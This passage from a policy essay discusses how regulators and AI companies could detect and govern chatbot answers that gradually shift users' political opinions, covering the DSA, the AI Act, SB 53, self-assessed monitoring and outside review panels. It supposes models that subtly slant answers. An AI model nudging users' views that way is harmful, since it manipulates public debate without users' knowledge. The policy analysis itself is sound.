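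Slanted answers about nuclear power would be a much harder case for a regulator than Grok's images. Grok posted the images in public, where anyone could sample them, and many may have been illegal individually, whereas the answers are private and lawful. Without access to company data, campaigners could not make a count like the CCDH's, and there might never be a scandal to prompt an investigation.

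### Monitoring under the AI laws

Europe also regulates the models themselves through its AI Act, which doesn't correspond closely to the DSA. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the Act's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, lists several ways of monitoring a model after release, including classifiers, human review, investigations and threat intelligence. These are better suited to catching propaganda networks than to finding a slant in ordinary answers.

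The framework allows for other evidence. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident through users' complaints, regulators or the press, so a newspaper's report on slanted answers could in theory start an inquiry. But the list of risks OpenAI then applies mostly covers attacks, deliberate campaigns and loss of control.

Belli objects that the AI Act and SB 53 both depend mainly on self-assessment. The company chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result, and nobody outside has to confirm it. Independent audits would make the results more trustworthy, but SB 53 would still not cover gradual harm, because it applies only to single incidents. Of these laws, the DSA comes closest to requiring a company to look for gradual harm.

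### Who should judge harm to public debate

Many people will object that a technology company should not decide what is healthy for public debate, and OpenAI is also wary of the role.

The stopping rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to shifts in either direction. It would halt a version that made people half a point more favourable or more hostile to nuclear power, so the company would not need a view on which was better. Doing nothing is not neutral either, since the company has already chosen a default and given it to everyone.

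But a rule that requires symmetry can block a legitimate correction. Suppose the old version exaggerated the death toll from a reactor accident and the new one gives the correct figure. Opinion ought to shift, but the rule would prevent it. Somebody has to decide whether a shift comes from better information or from a change in emphasis. Experts can usually settle whether a death toll is right, but not how much space an answer should give to cost. It would make sense to pause the release when a shift crosses the threshold and have outsiders review it. The company would then withdraw the new version only if the reviewers found no good reason for the shift.

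There is also no scientific reason to choose half a point rather than a quarter of a point or two points. The same is true of California's 50 deaths and the DSA's 45 million users. A threshold is useful mainly because it commits the company before it knows the result. But people will disagree about whether a shift in opinion is bad at all, whereas almost everyone agrees that 50 deaths are bad.

Attempts to measure political bias have run into this disagreement. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that OpenAI's paper on bias never defines the term, and says the company's test looks for particular behaviour, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side of a dispute. Measuring changes in opinion would avoid some arguments about definitions but create others about which topics to test. A company that tested opinions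 on nuclear power but not immigration would be accused of having a motive. It could answer this by drawing topics at random from the political questions people ask, or by letting a panel from several parties choose them.

Belli would prefer the law to define safety, as it does for food, where official inspectors take samples and the seller does not set the standard. This would remove the company's conflict of interest. But nobody can say how much influence harms a democracy, whereas scientists can often say what dose of a contaminant makes people ill. A government would also have a conflict of interest, because it wants to win the next election and might call a chatbot's answer slanted merely for criticizing it. Foreign governments may interfere too. Vergnolle reports that the American administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly.

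The safest arrangement is probably to divide the work. The company would run the trials, since it controls the product, and an outside panel would choose the topics and thresholds. Regulators would ensure that the trials took place and that independent researchers could check the data, but would have no power to decide which opinions the public should hold. Companies would dislike the cost and the publicity, and people would argue about who sat on the panel. Those arguments would at least be public, whereas now a few employees can change the default answer for hundreds of millions of people without anyone else knowing.
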